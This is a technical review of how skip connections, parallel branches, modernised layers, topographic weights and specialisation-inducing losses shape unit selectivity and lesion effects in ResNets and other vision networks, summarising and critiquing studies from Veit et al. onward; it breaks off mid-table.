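Take a ResNet with three blocks, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and call its input $y_0$. Each block adds its output to its input, so $y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)$, and so on. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substitute each equation into the next:

$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$

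Information can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. If an experimenter deletes block 2 but leaves its skip connection in place, the four paths that go around block 2 remain.

| Blocks on the path | After deleting block 2 |
|---|---|
| None | Open |
| 1 | Open |
| 2 | Closed |
| 3 | Open |
| 1 and 2 | Closed |
| 1 and 3 | Open |
| 2 and 3 | Closed |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Closed |

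A residual network with *n* blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block halves that number, so deleting one block from a three-block network leaves four of its eight paths. A plain three-layer network computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$ and has only one path, so deleting any layer leaves none.

The formula for the output has four terms, and it would split into eight, one for each path, only if the blocks were linear. The blocks contain rectifiers, and rectifying two numbers before adding them can give a different result from rectifying their sum. For example, 3 and −2 give 3 + 0 = 3 if rectified separately, but 1 if added first. A block's response to the signal from one path therefore depends on the signals arriving along the others. Deleting block 2 also changes the input to block 3, so a path that stays open may no longer carry the same signal.

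### Deleting and reordering layers

Veit and colleagues deleted layers from two networks trained on CIFAR-10: a 110-layer ResNet with 54 two-layer blocks, and a 15-layer plain network in the style of VGG. Every layer of the plain network had 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion.

Deleting any single layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the channel maps; removing one did modest damage. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

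The ResNet's error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks. With ten of the 54 gone it was about 20%, compared with 6% for the intact network, and with 20 gone performance dropped severely. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper puts it at roughly one in a million, but $2^{10}$ is 1,024.)

Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks, so that some late operations came before early ones. Error again rose gradually as they shuffled more. They compare the ResNet to an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions are averaged, which gets slightly worse each time it loses a member. The comparison is loose, since the members of an ensemble are separate networks and the paths through a ResNet draw on the same set of blocks.

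The plain network would have collapsed even if the deleted layer had done nothing important. Channel 5 of one layer need not represent the same thing as channel 5 of the next, so deleting a layer gives the following one a scrambled input. In a ResNet, addition ties channel 5 of a block's output to channel 5 of its input. Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, describe this as breaking a symmetry. The units in a layer of a plain network can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes, whereas a skip connection fixes each unit's place relative to the layer before.

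### Which paths matter in training

A network learns from gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the input of the 110-layer ResNet along paths of different lengths. Over 95% of its paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with each block it passes. They multiplied the gradient per path by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These paths are 10 to 34 layers deep and make up 0.45% of all paths.

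To check that the short paths are enough for training, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images, which kept most paths within the effective range. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, so the long paths were evidently not needed.

This also helps explain why deletions do so little harm. If *d* of *n* blocks are gone, the share of paths through *x* blocks that survives is

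$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$

Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves intact about a third of the 5-block paths and a tenth of the 10-block paths, but only about one in 2,800 of the 27-block paths. Most of the paths it destroys contributed little.

### Refining features instead of replacing them

The path count doesn't explain how a block can cope when the blocks before it disappear. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raise this objection and offer another account. They divide a ResNet into stages, which are runs of blocks with the same number of channels. Within a stage, they argue, the blocks do not compute new features but successively improve their estimates of the same ones. If $a_i^k$ is the value of channel *i* after block *k*, and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, the estimates should be right on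 average:

$\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$

For a given image, a channel's estimate of a feature might be 5.1 after the first block of a stage, 3.7 after the second and 4.0 after the third. Deleting the second block would make the estimate worse but wouldn't remove the feature. Downsampling blocks start a new set of features, so deleting one should do more harm, and it did in the deletion experiments.

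Greff and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 images in a ResNet-50. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the earlier blocks tended to underestimate. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the target is the stage's final output, the difference from it will usually shrink as fewer blocks remain, even if each block adds something unrelated.

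The images that most activate individual channels are more direct evidence. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, collected the top nine images for a channel after each block of a ResNet-50. For channel 1660 in the last stage, one of the nine showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second, and all nine after the third. They picked this example because it was striking, but they also drew channels at random. For one of those, the number of images showing men in suits rose from seven to nine, while another channel, which responded to mosaic patterns, barely changed.

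In AlexNet, channel numbers don't correspond from one layer to the next, so Chu and colleagues looked for units in neighbouring layers that shared top images. Few pairs shared more than one, and clear cases of refinement were rare. Nine images per channel is a very small sample, and top images can make a unit look more specialised than it is, as with AlexNet's monarch unit.

### Where refinement stops

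Some blocks do replace features. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, measured how large each block's contribution $F(h)$ is compared with its input *h*. They also derived what a small contribution should do to the loss:

$\text{loss}(h + F(h)) \approx \text{loss}(h) + F(h) \cdot \dfrac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial h}$

The loss falls if the last term is negative, which happens when the block moves the activations against the gradient. In all four ResNet designs tested, blocks did this on average, most strongly near the output. Later blocks also made smaller changes, as expected from refinement.

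The effect of deleting an early block depended on the network's design. Two of the networks had no convolutions on the main path except the one at the start. In these, the first block's contribution was up to twice the size of its input, and deleting that block was catastrophic. The other two, a standard 110-layer ResNet and a wider one, also had convolutions on the connections between stages, and no single deletion did drastic damage. Adding skip connections therefore does not guarantee the resilience that Veit and colleagues found.

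Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied how each channel combines its incoming value with the block's contribution. He synthesised one image that excites the incoming value and another that excites the block's contribution, then divided the channel's final response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means the incoming feature passes through, a low ratio means the block overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means the channel responds to both features.

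Downsampling blocks mostly overwrote, as the refinement account predicts. The other blocks had all three kinds, except the last, which overwrote every channel although it does not downsample. ResNet18 has only two blocks per stage, so it has less room for gradual refinement than ResNet-50. The ratio also depends on just two synthesised images per channel, which may be unlike the channel's normal inputs.

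Adding two features can also produce a property that neither had alone. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) looked for channels whose incoming value responds to a small version of a pattern while the block's contribution responds to a larger version. The sum then responds to the pattern at both sizes. In each of two blocks, about 18% of the channels met the criteria (23 channels in one block and 46 in the other).

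### What a lesion removes

Because each channel in a ResNet is a running total, the effect of a lesion depends on where the experimenter makes it.

| Set to zero | What the network loses | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden unit inside a block | Its share of everything the block adds | The block's other units and the skip connection |
| One channel of the block's output, before the addition | The block's contribution to that channel | The value the channel already had |
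| The same channel, after the addition | Everything accumulated in the channel so far | Whatever later blocks add |
| A channel in a plain network | The only copy of its activations | The layer's other channels |

Suppose channel 40 enters block 5 with a value of 2.0, block 5 adds 0.5 and block 6 adds 0.3, for a total of 2.8. If block 6 still adds 0.3, zeroing block 5's contribution leaves 2.3, while zeroing the channel after block 5's addition leaves 0.3. An experimenter could correctly report that "channel 40 of block 5" matters little or a great deal, depending on which value they zeroed.

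If lesioning a unit inside a block has little effect, the unit may be irrelevant, or the network may compensate for its loss. The skip connection might already carry the same information past the block, or a later block might supply it. Removing the related contributions together can help separate these explanations, as it did when Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from MambaVision.

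Lesioning a channel after the addition is closer to removing a channel from a plain network, but the channel may contain contributions from several blocks, so a large effect doesn't show which contributions mattered.

Longon lesioned the size-tolerant channels after the skip connection's addition step, replacing each channel with its mean. For comparison, he lesioned equal numbers of other channels, chosen because removing them did about as much damage on ordinary images, or more. When he enlarged the test images by cropping them, removing the size-tolerant channels did disproportionately more harm. The effect was consistent but small, and he notes that the network may have other ways of recognising objects at different sizes.

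Where selectivity is measured also matters. In a standard ResNet, a block's contribution does not pass through a rectifier before the addition, so it can be negative. The class selectivity index is not valid for negative activations. It can be used after the addition and the rectifier that follows, but there it describes the combined signal from this and earlier blocks. A channel could therefore be highly selective even if the latest block contributed nothing selective to it.

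### The same 34 layers with and without skips

Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, made one of the few direct comparisons of what units respond to with and without skip connections. They used the same procedure to train a ResNet34 on ImageNet and a PlainNet34 with the same layers but no skip connections. For a given channel, they collected the 16 image patches that activated it most, averaged all the patches that activated it at all, and synthesised a preferred input.

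In the ResNet, a channel's preference stayed similar from layer to layer. For example, the researchers followed channel 18 from patches 11 pixels wide near the input to patches 59 pixels wide in the seventh layer. They attribute the similarity to the skip connections, which fits the results from ResNet-50. But they judged the similarity by eye from a few channels, and the averaged patches show only broad tendencies in deeper layers.

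They also counted channels that stayed at zero for every validation image, just before the first block:

| Network | Silent channels | Rise in loss, noise in all of them | Rise in loss, noise in one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 13 | 1.27 | 0.024 |
| PlainNet34 | 2 | About 0 | About 0 |

The noise consisted of random numbers, with negative ones set to zero, at every position in the channel. A loss increase of 1.27 is large, since it means the probability the network gives to the correct class falls, on a typical image, to about 28% of what it was. The ResNet depends on those channels staying silent at that point. A lesion would have missed this, because setting a silent channel to zero changes nothing.

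Kobayashi and Shouno suggest that the network reserves the channels for features that later layers compute. If a later block writes a feature into an empty channel, early noise in that channel would travel along the skip connection and corrupt the feature. They did not test this, but one could check whether the 13 channels become active later in the first stage, and whether noise in them does less harm when it cannot travel along the skip connections.

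The wiring alone explains part of the contrast. In the plain network, noise can reach later layers only through learned weights, and nothing in training keeps those weights large for a channel that is always silent. The skip connection passes the noise on at full strength whatever the network has learned. The wiring doesn't explain why the two networks have different numbers of silent channels. With only one network of each kind, that difference could be due to the random starting weights.

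The silent channels that Kobayashi and Shouno counted do not contradict Orhan and Pitkow's argument that skip connections keep units active. They reason that a unit whose incoming weights shrink to zero goes dead in a plain network, but still receives input if it has a skip connection. The silent channels come before the first skip connection, so they receive input only through ordinary weights.

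### Where the classes separate

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, asked at what depth a network starts to use different channels for different classes. They took trained networks, left the weights alone, and learned a mask for each class that keeps some channels and removes others. For a channel with activation *r* and mask value *μ* between 0 and 1, the mask minimises

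$\beta\,(\mu r)^2 + (r - \mu r)^2$

summed over the channels, plus the error in recognising the class. The first term favours removing activity, the second favours preserving it, and *β* sets the balance. After training, they keep every channel with a mask value above 0.5. The kept channels form the "sub-architecture" for that class.

The masked networks recognised their own classes with over 90% accuracy in most cases. That proves little, because a network masked for goldfish may answer "goldfish" whatever it sees, as the paper acknowledges. Hu and colleagues therefore used two other measures:

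- **Similarity.** For two classes, divide the number of channels that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps. If one class keeps channels 1 to 4 and the other keeps channels 3 to 5, they share two out of five, or 40%.
- **Hit rate.** Join four pictures of different classes into a collage, run it through the network masked for one of them, and mark the most active 5% of positions in each layer. The hit rate is the share of marked positions that fall on the right picture. Random positions would score 25%.

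In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the masks for different classes shared about 90% or more of their channels in the first seven layers. The hit rate began to rise in the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet50, mask similarity began to fall in the fourth layer, and the hit rate peaked in the 16th layer instead of the last. In DenseNet121, mask similarity was low throughout, and the hit rate rose gradually but was not high in any layer. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet's skip connections let the network finish separating classes early, whereas DenseNet's much denser connections mix class information across layers.

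"Early" here means relative to the end of the network, since the 16th layer of ResNet50 is deeper than any convolutional layer in VGG16. The dip after the peak may also come from the collage test, because each position in ResNet50's last layers can receive input from the entire collage. A unit may therefore respond to the goldfish at a position that lies over a neighbouring picture.

Mask size could explain some of the differences in similarity. Average similarity between ImageNet classes that the network does not confuse was 74% in VGG16, 57% in ResNet50 and 51% in DenseNet121. If every mask kept a random share *p* of the channels, the expected similarity would be about *p* / (2 − *p*), so shares of 85%, 73% and 68% would produce these averages. The classes in ResNet50 might therefore use more distinct sets of channels, or each class might just use fewer channels. Comparing the real masks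 with random masks of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

The masks seem to capture something about the classes. In every network, a class's mask was more similar to the masks of classes it was mistaken for than to those of other classes, by 2 to 7 percentage points on ImageNet. But VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 differ in depth, width and many other ways, so the study doesn't show that skip connections alone cause the differences between their results.

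### A skip connection for colour

Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, added a single connection to existing designs, which makes the comparison cleaner. The connection carries the output of the first group of layers directly to the last group, where colour information from near the input can combine with complex features. They took the idea from a pathway in the primate brain that links an early relay station to the visual area V4. They tested the connection in VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on four small image datasets.

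They measured a unit's colour selectivity by turning the 100 images that activate it most into greyscale:

$\text{colour selectivity} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{total activation in greyscale}}{\text{total activation in colour}}$

If the total falls from 80 to 20, the unit scores 0.75. A unit that ignores colour scores 0.

The connection improved accuracy in every network on every dataset, with the largest relative gain, 42%, in VGG16 on a dataset of flowers. But it did not produce more colour-selective units. The distribution of scores depended mainly on the dataset, and the modified networks had more units with low scores.

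The modified networks generally relied more on their colour-selective units than the originals did. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues tested this by removing all the units in the last group of layers whose scores fell within a given range. Removing the most colour-selective units, with scores above 0.75, generally hurt the modified networks more, and in the clearest cases the additional loss was 9 or 10 percentage points. The number of selective units had not grown, so counting them would have missed the effect.

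Some of that additional loss may occur only because a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. The study also reports the best of five training runs for each network, which gives little indication of how much the results vary between runs. The new connection also added weights, though only about 0.2% of the total in VGG16. Adding the same number of weights elsewhere would test whether the result depends on the direct route to the early layers.

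### Recent matched comparisons

Researchers have compared networks with and without skip connections more often since 2025, but mostly to study training or the quality of whole layers. *ResNet* (2025) reports the accuracy and loss of a ResNet-18 with and without skips on CIFAR-10. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) uses a much larger sample, with 50 networks of each kind in each comparison. It finds that networks with skip connections have more regions of input space in which they behave linearly. Neither result shows which inputs any individual unit responds to most strongly.

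Matched transformers with and without skip connections were long hard to obtain. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, found that self-attention fails catastrophically to train without a skip connection, while convolutional networks still perform well. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), which covers 48 small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with three, six or nine layers, suggests what goes wrong. The networks without skips used fewer and fewer independent directions as depth increased. In two of the eight deepest of these, the activations collapsed onto nearly a single direction and accuracy fell to chance. It would be pointless to compare the selectivity of units in such a network with that of units in an ordinary one. Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, worked on training transformers without skips, arguing that skip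 connections stabilise training but disrupt the hierarchy of features.

Two newer studies support the second half of that argument. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) makes the skip connections weaker with depth in a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A simple classifier trained on the network's features then reached 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 67.8%. The paper's explanation is that full-strength skips inject an "echo" of shallow features into deep layers.

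Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, removed the skips from an image generator's encoder, which extracts features from a noisy picture. They then classified each picture by the labels of the pictures with the most similar features. On slightly noisy pictures, an ordinary 20-block encoder reached 31.1% accuracy and an ordinary 12-block encoder reached 21.8%. The 12-block encoder without skips beat the 20-block one by 9.8 points. But it also had different starting weights and passed the outputs of all its blocks to the rest of the generator, so removing the skips may not explain the whole improvement.

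In both studies, deep layers separated the classes better when skip connections were weakened or removed. This is consistent with the idea that later blocks in a ResNet preserve earlier features. The result does not show that individual units became more class-selective, because the class information could lie in directions that combine many units.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing single units. It compares 24-layer language models with and without skip connections using excess kurtosis, which measures how much rare extreme values dominate a set of numbers. A bell curve scores 0, and a unit that outputs 10 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest scores about 95. The models with skips developed extreme activations, while excess kurtosis stayed near 0 in those without.

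The proposed mathematical explanation, which assumes simplified networks, is that an ordinary layer makes each output a mixture of *d* inputs. Mixing averages out extreme values, so excess kurtosis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. A skip connection adds each input back unmixed, which preserves its extreme values. If this is right, skip connections help individual channels stand out. But an extreme value can occur for reasons unrelated to any class or feature. Keeping activations close to a normal distribution also required particular starting weights and training methods, not just the absence of skip connections.

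Experimenters could make the missing measurement in convolutional networks by training 20 ResNets and 20 plain networks, all with 18 layers, a depth at which plain networks still train well. They would record the class selectivity index after each addition in the ResNets and at the same layers in the plain networks. Comparing the two would show whether skip connections account for any of the gap in selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos found between VGG16 and ResNet20. Removing matched groups of channels at the same points would test whether the two kinds of network depend equally on their selective units.

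## Other design features that affect specialisation

Several design choices could change how units specialise, including adding skip connections, splitting layers into parallel branches, replacing old components with newer ones, giving each part of the image its own weights, and adding loss terms that reward separation. Any of these might create specialised units that the network would otherwise lack, or might only gather units that would have specialised anyway into one place, where they are easier to notice.

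### Parallel branches

AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two halves so that two graphics processors could share the work, and the halves exchange no information until after the second layer. After training, the first-layer units in one half were black-and-white edge detectors, while those in the other half responded to broad patches of colour. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) used synthesised images to show that this division continues in the second layer.

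The suspected cause of branch specialisation is a feedback loop between layers. If one branch happens to start with slightly more curve fragments in its first layer, its second layer can build curves more easily than the other branch's can. Once the second layer builds curves, additional fragments in the first layer become more useful.

The clearest examples come from the four-branch modules of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). In the first module, the branch with 5 × 5 filters has only 32 of the 256 units but contains all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white. In the second module, the same branch has 96 of the 480 units and contains all 30 that respond to curves, circles and spirals. Voss and colleagues estimate the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in $10^{8}$ for the first module and one in $10^{20}$ for the second.

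Those odds are calculated as if each unit were placed in a branch independently. The 30 curve units are similar and share many inputs, so they might have ended up together in any branch. The odds are good evidence that similar units group together, but they don't explain why the curve units are in this branch.

Filter size may help explain why the second module's 5 × 5 branch specialises in curves, since its filters are the largest in the module. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the first module's 5 × 5 branch doesn't specialise in curves, even though the two modules are neighbours and contain similar features. Branch size may also matter, since specialisation is clearest where a branch is a small part of its layer. In AlexNet's later layers, which are split in half, Voss and colleagues found only dozens of small clusters that might be noise.

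The colour split is remarkably consistent. It returns when AlexNet is retrained, when other designs have their first layers split in two, and when the training images are scenes instead of ImageNet photographs. Perhaps ordinary networks already contain the same division and the branches only make it visible. To test this, Voss and colleagues took the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and broke them down into patterns with a singular value decomposition:

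$|W_{ij}| = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_{ik}\, v_{jk}$

Here $|W_{ij}|$ is the strength of the link from first-layer unit *i* to second-layer unit *j*, and $\sigma_k$ is the importance of pattern *k*. First-layer units with similar values of $u$ tend to connect to the same second-layer units. The most important pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse.

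This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by level of detail. A small network with four branches did so: one branch handled fine black-and-white patterns, one medium patterns that were mostly black and white, one medium colour and one coarse colour. The branches specialised without a separate mechanism for each, although Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists who commented on the paper, note that many of their colleagues would expect each specialised brain area to need its own developmental mechanism.

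Voss and colleagues extend the idea to ResNets. Because each block adds its output to a running total, a series of blocks can be redrawn as parallel branches. They report that in very deep ResNets, such as ResNet-152, blocks typically specialise, though they give no counts like those for InceptionV1. The redrawing is only approximate, since a block can use the outputs of earlier blocks, while truly parallel branches don't receive each other's outputs. It fits the finding that a 110-layer ResNet still works when some of its blocks are swapped. It also suggests that researchers should look for specialised units inside the blocks, because the running total mixes the outputs of many blocks.

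### Modernised layers

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements and found almost all of its last-layer units readable, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes the original's confusing units to architectural problems that made its later layers "overflow". Designers introduced the improvements to help deep layers learn, and he regards the readable units as an unintended benefit.

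高 gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern design with over 99% readable units in its last layer. ConvNeXt has skip connections, but it also has larger filters, a different form of normalisation and a smoother activation function than older convolutional networks. Because these improvements were made together, the result can't be credited to any one of them.

Several design changes within the Inception family could affect specialisation. According to *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), the second version added batch normalisation and the third broke up large filters into smaller steps. The paper then added skip connections and found that they greatly sped up training, although very deep networks could perform competitively without them. Batch normalisation is also a plausible contributor, since Morcos and colleagues found that it changed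 both the selectivity index and the mutual information of units. To find out which change matters, someone would have to add them to InceptionV1 one at a time and rate the units after each.

The tools for viewing units also improved. According to 高, researchers once thought people could understand only about 5% of the units in InceptionV1's last layer, but that share rises considerably when they view the same network with the new methods. Design still seems to matter, because when Cammarata retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are messy again.

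Readability is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata warns that his percentages for language models depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing", and the same is presumably true of image units. A jump from almost no readable units to almost all is too large to come from small shifts in the threshold. But the jump could partly reflect how well each network learned, since he has also said that better-performing models are easier to interpret. Comparing the old and new designs at equal accuracy would help separate the effect of design from that of performance.

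Width had a different effect. 高 describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no skip connection around it, so everything later layers learn about the image must pass through those ten channels. All ten were readable, but they covered more. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two covered many kinds of circle. (高 describes all 480 original units as curve detectors, but this is the layer in which Voss and colleagues count 30.)

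Ten units are too few for each of 1,000 classes to have its own, so later layers must tell a spaniel from a terrier by the pattern of activity across the ten channels and their positions. The layer's code for classes is therefore distributed, even though its individual units are easy to describe.

### Separate weights for each place

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so unlike the brain, it can't develop one area for faces and another for tools. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig et al., 2025) removes this constraint with All-TNNs (all-topographic neural networks), in which each position is a separate unit that learns its own weights. Each layer's units lie on a flat sheet, and a smoothness term in the loss penalises neighbours for having different weights. The strength of this penalty is a hyperparameter, $\alpha$.

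Five networks of each type were trained to sort photographs into 565 categories. Convolutional networks reached 43.2% accuracy, networks with separate weights but no smoothing reached 36.9%, and All-TNNs, which add smoothing, reached between 34.5% and 36.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from giving up shared weights.

In the last layer of the All-TNNs, units selective for faces, places or tools formed clusters, and stronger smoothing produced smoother maps. Without smoothing, selective units still appeared but were scattered.

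The first layer had a different kind of map. In its middle, neighbouring units preferred edges at many different angles, while towards the borders they preferred similar ones. Lu and colleagues used this variety to choose which quarter of the units to remove:

| Network | Intact accuracy | After removing mixed regions | After removing uniform regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN, $\alpha$ = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
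| All-TNN, $\alpha$ = 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha$ = 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
| No smoothing | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |

In the All-TNNs, units in uniform regions were largely redundant, as expected if many of them do nearly the same thing. The network without smoothing showed the reverse, but its regions hardly differed in variety, so the labels "mixed" and "uniform" mean little there.

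The mixed regions also lie where the useful part of the image usually falls. When Lu and colleagues shifted every training image 30 pixels down and to the right, the mixed region shifted too. Removing it from that network cut accuracy from 25.0% to 3.5%, while removing uniform regions cut it only to 22.1%. The mixed region's importance therefore doesn't depend on being in the middle of the sheet. But removing it also removes the units that receive the most useful part of the image, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the units' variety from the effect of their location. Removing the same central area from a network without smoothing would show how much of the damage is due to location alone.

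### Competition between groups of units

Experimenters can also ask for specialisation directly, through the loss. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of units compete for images. They mainly used a small convolutional network with three fully connected hidden layers of 512 units, and divided the second of these into four modules. For each image, they calculated the overall activity $E_k$ of each module (the square root of the sum of its squared activations) and silenced all but the most active one. They also converted the activities into shares:

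$q_k = \dfrac{e^{E_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j/\tau}}$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives the most active module a larger share. The loss then includes an extra term, the average entropy of the shares for single images minus the entropy of the average shares. Entropy is 0 when one module has everything and highest when all modules have equal shares. With two modules and two images, the possibilities look like this:

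| How the images use the modules | Average entropy per image | Entropy of average shares | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use both modules equally | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both use only module 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each uses a different module | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Only the last arrangement lowers the loss. The extra term never uses class labels, although the ordinary classification loss does.

Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. The table gives this as a percentage of the maximum possible with four modules. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

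| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Class information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 3% | 47.8% | 8% |
| Trained to have weak links between modules | 57.7% | 4% | 49.0% | 10% |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 47% | 48.9% | 36% |

Competition lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about one point, and the differences on CIFAR-100 were smaller than the variation between runs. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Separating the wiring, by contrast, barely raised the class information, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that modular wiring doesn't guarantee specialised function.

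The lesion results are less impressive. For each class, Rossigneux and Haroun removed the module that class used most, then compared how much accuracy fell on the module's own classes with how much it fell on all the others.

| Network | Hidden layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Weak links between modules | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
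| Competing modules | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Weak links between modules | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competing modules | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second hidden layer, the difference is almost the same with competition as in an ordinary network, whose "modules" are arbitrary blocks of units. Any block that is unusually active for a class tends to matter more for that class. Competition clearly increases the difference only in the third layer. The network with weak links does well on this test partly because one or two of its modules handle most of the classes, whereas the competing modules share them evenly.

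The position and number of modules also affect accuracy. In single training runs, competition lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first hidden layer and raised it by 0.3 points in the third. Early features are probably useful to many classes, so limiting each image to a quarter of them excludes features that would help classify it. Dividing the second layer into 16 modules instead of four lowered accuracy to 56.8%.

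The method also works in other designs. In ResNet-18, class information reached 77% of its maximum and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. In a small vision transformer, class information rose from 5% to 81% and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Skip connections evidently don't prevent this kind of specialisation.

A module could work alone only if the losing modules were silenced during training. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept the extra loss but left every module active, the modules still became selective for particular classes. However, they also came to depend on one another, so accuracy fell when only one was left running.

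Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, separated groups of units in recurrent networks by penalising the information the groups shared. The networks performed well at remembering two bits independently or separating two mixed chaotic signals. They developed clear functional groups, but their wiring became only moderately modular. The groups appeared in the correlations between units' activity before they appeared in the weights. Tomoda and colleagues infer that function probably drives structure, although this order alone does not establish causation.

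### Pressure to use few connections

A penalty on weights can produce groups of units even when it doesn't specify any groups. Shi and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute five things from two binary numbers, *a* and *b*: their sum, their product, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each computation has its own outputs, but all five share the hidden layers. The loss includes a penalty proportional to the average of $|w|^\gamma$ over the weights in each layer.

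The exponent $\gamma$ determines whether the penalty reduces weights to zero or only shrinks them. With $\gamma$ = 1, the penalty pushes a weight of 0.001 towards zero as strongly as it pushes a weight of 0.1, so a weight that contributes little reaches zero. With $\gamma$ = 2, the push on the smaller weight is a hundred times weaker, and many tiny weights remain.

To measure specialisation, Shi and colleagues switched off one weight at a time and recorded how much each rule's output changed. They counted a weight as important for a rule if it was in the top quarter of its layer. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule *r*, the weight's score is

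$z = \dfrac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$

A weight that serves all five rules equally scores 0, one that serves two equally scores 0.375, and one that serves a single rule scores 1. A layer's score is an average in which weights with larger effects count more.

The scores during training come from a faster estimate of each weight's effect. Without a penalty, the three layers ended with scores of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A moderate penalty with $\gamma$ = 1 raised the third layer's score to 0.88, about what a weight scores when 95% of its effect falls on one rule. The first layer's score changed much less. A penalty of the same strength with $\gamma$ = 2 produced less specialisation in the deeper layers, so eliminating weights seems to matter more than shrinking them.

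The separate outputs help explain why the third layer changed most. If a unit in that layer is linked to the outputs for all five rules and the penalty removes four of those links, all the weights leading into the unit then affect only the remaining rule. Weights in the first layer are more likely to remain shared because that layer is much further from the outputs and four of the five rules use each input number.

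Shi and colleagues also switched off all weights except those important for one rule. The resulting subnetworks preserved that rule better than the others. A small transformer trained on the same rules showed the same pattern, though the drop in accuracy on the other rules varied from task to task. Accuracy is the share of output digits a subnetwork gets right, so guessing would score about half if the digits were evenly balanced. It is also reported relative to the full network trained with the same penalty, so it leaves out any accuracy lost to the penalty itself.

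### Creating specialisation or gathering it

Some of these measures depend on where the units sit, and this affects what a high score means.

| Feature | Does the measure depend on position? | Accuracy compared with a network without the feature | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches | Yes | Not compared | Gathers similar units |
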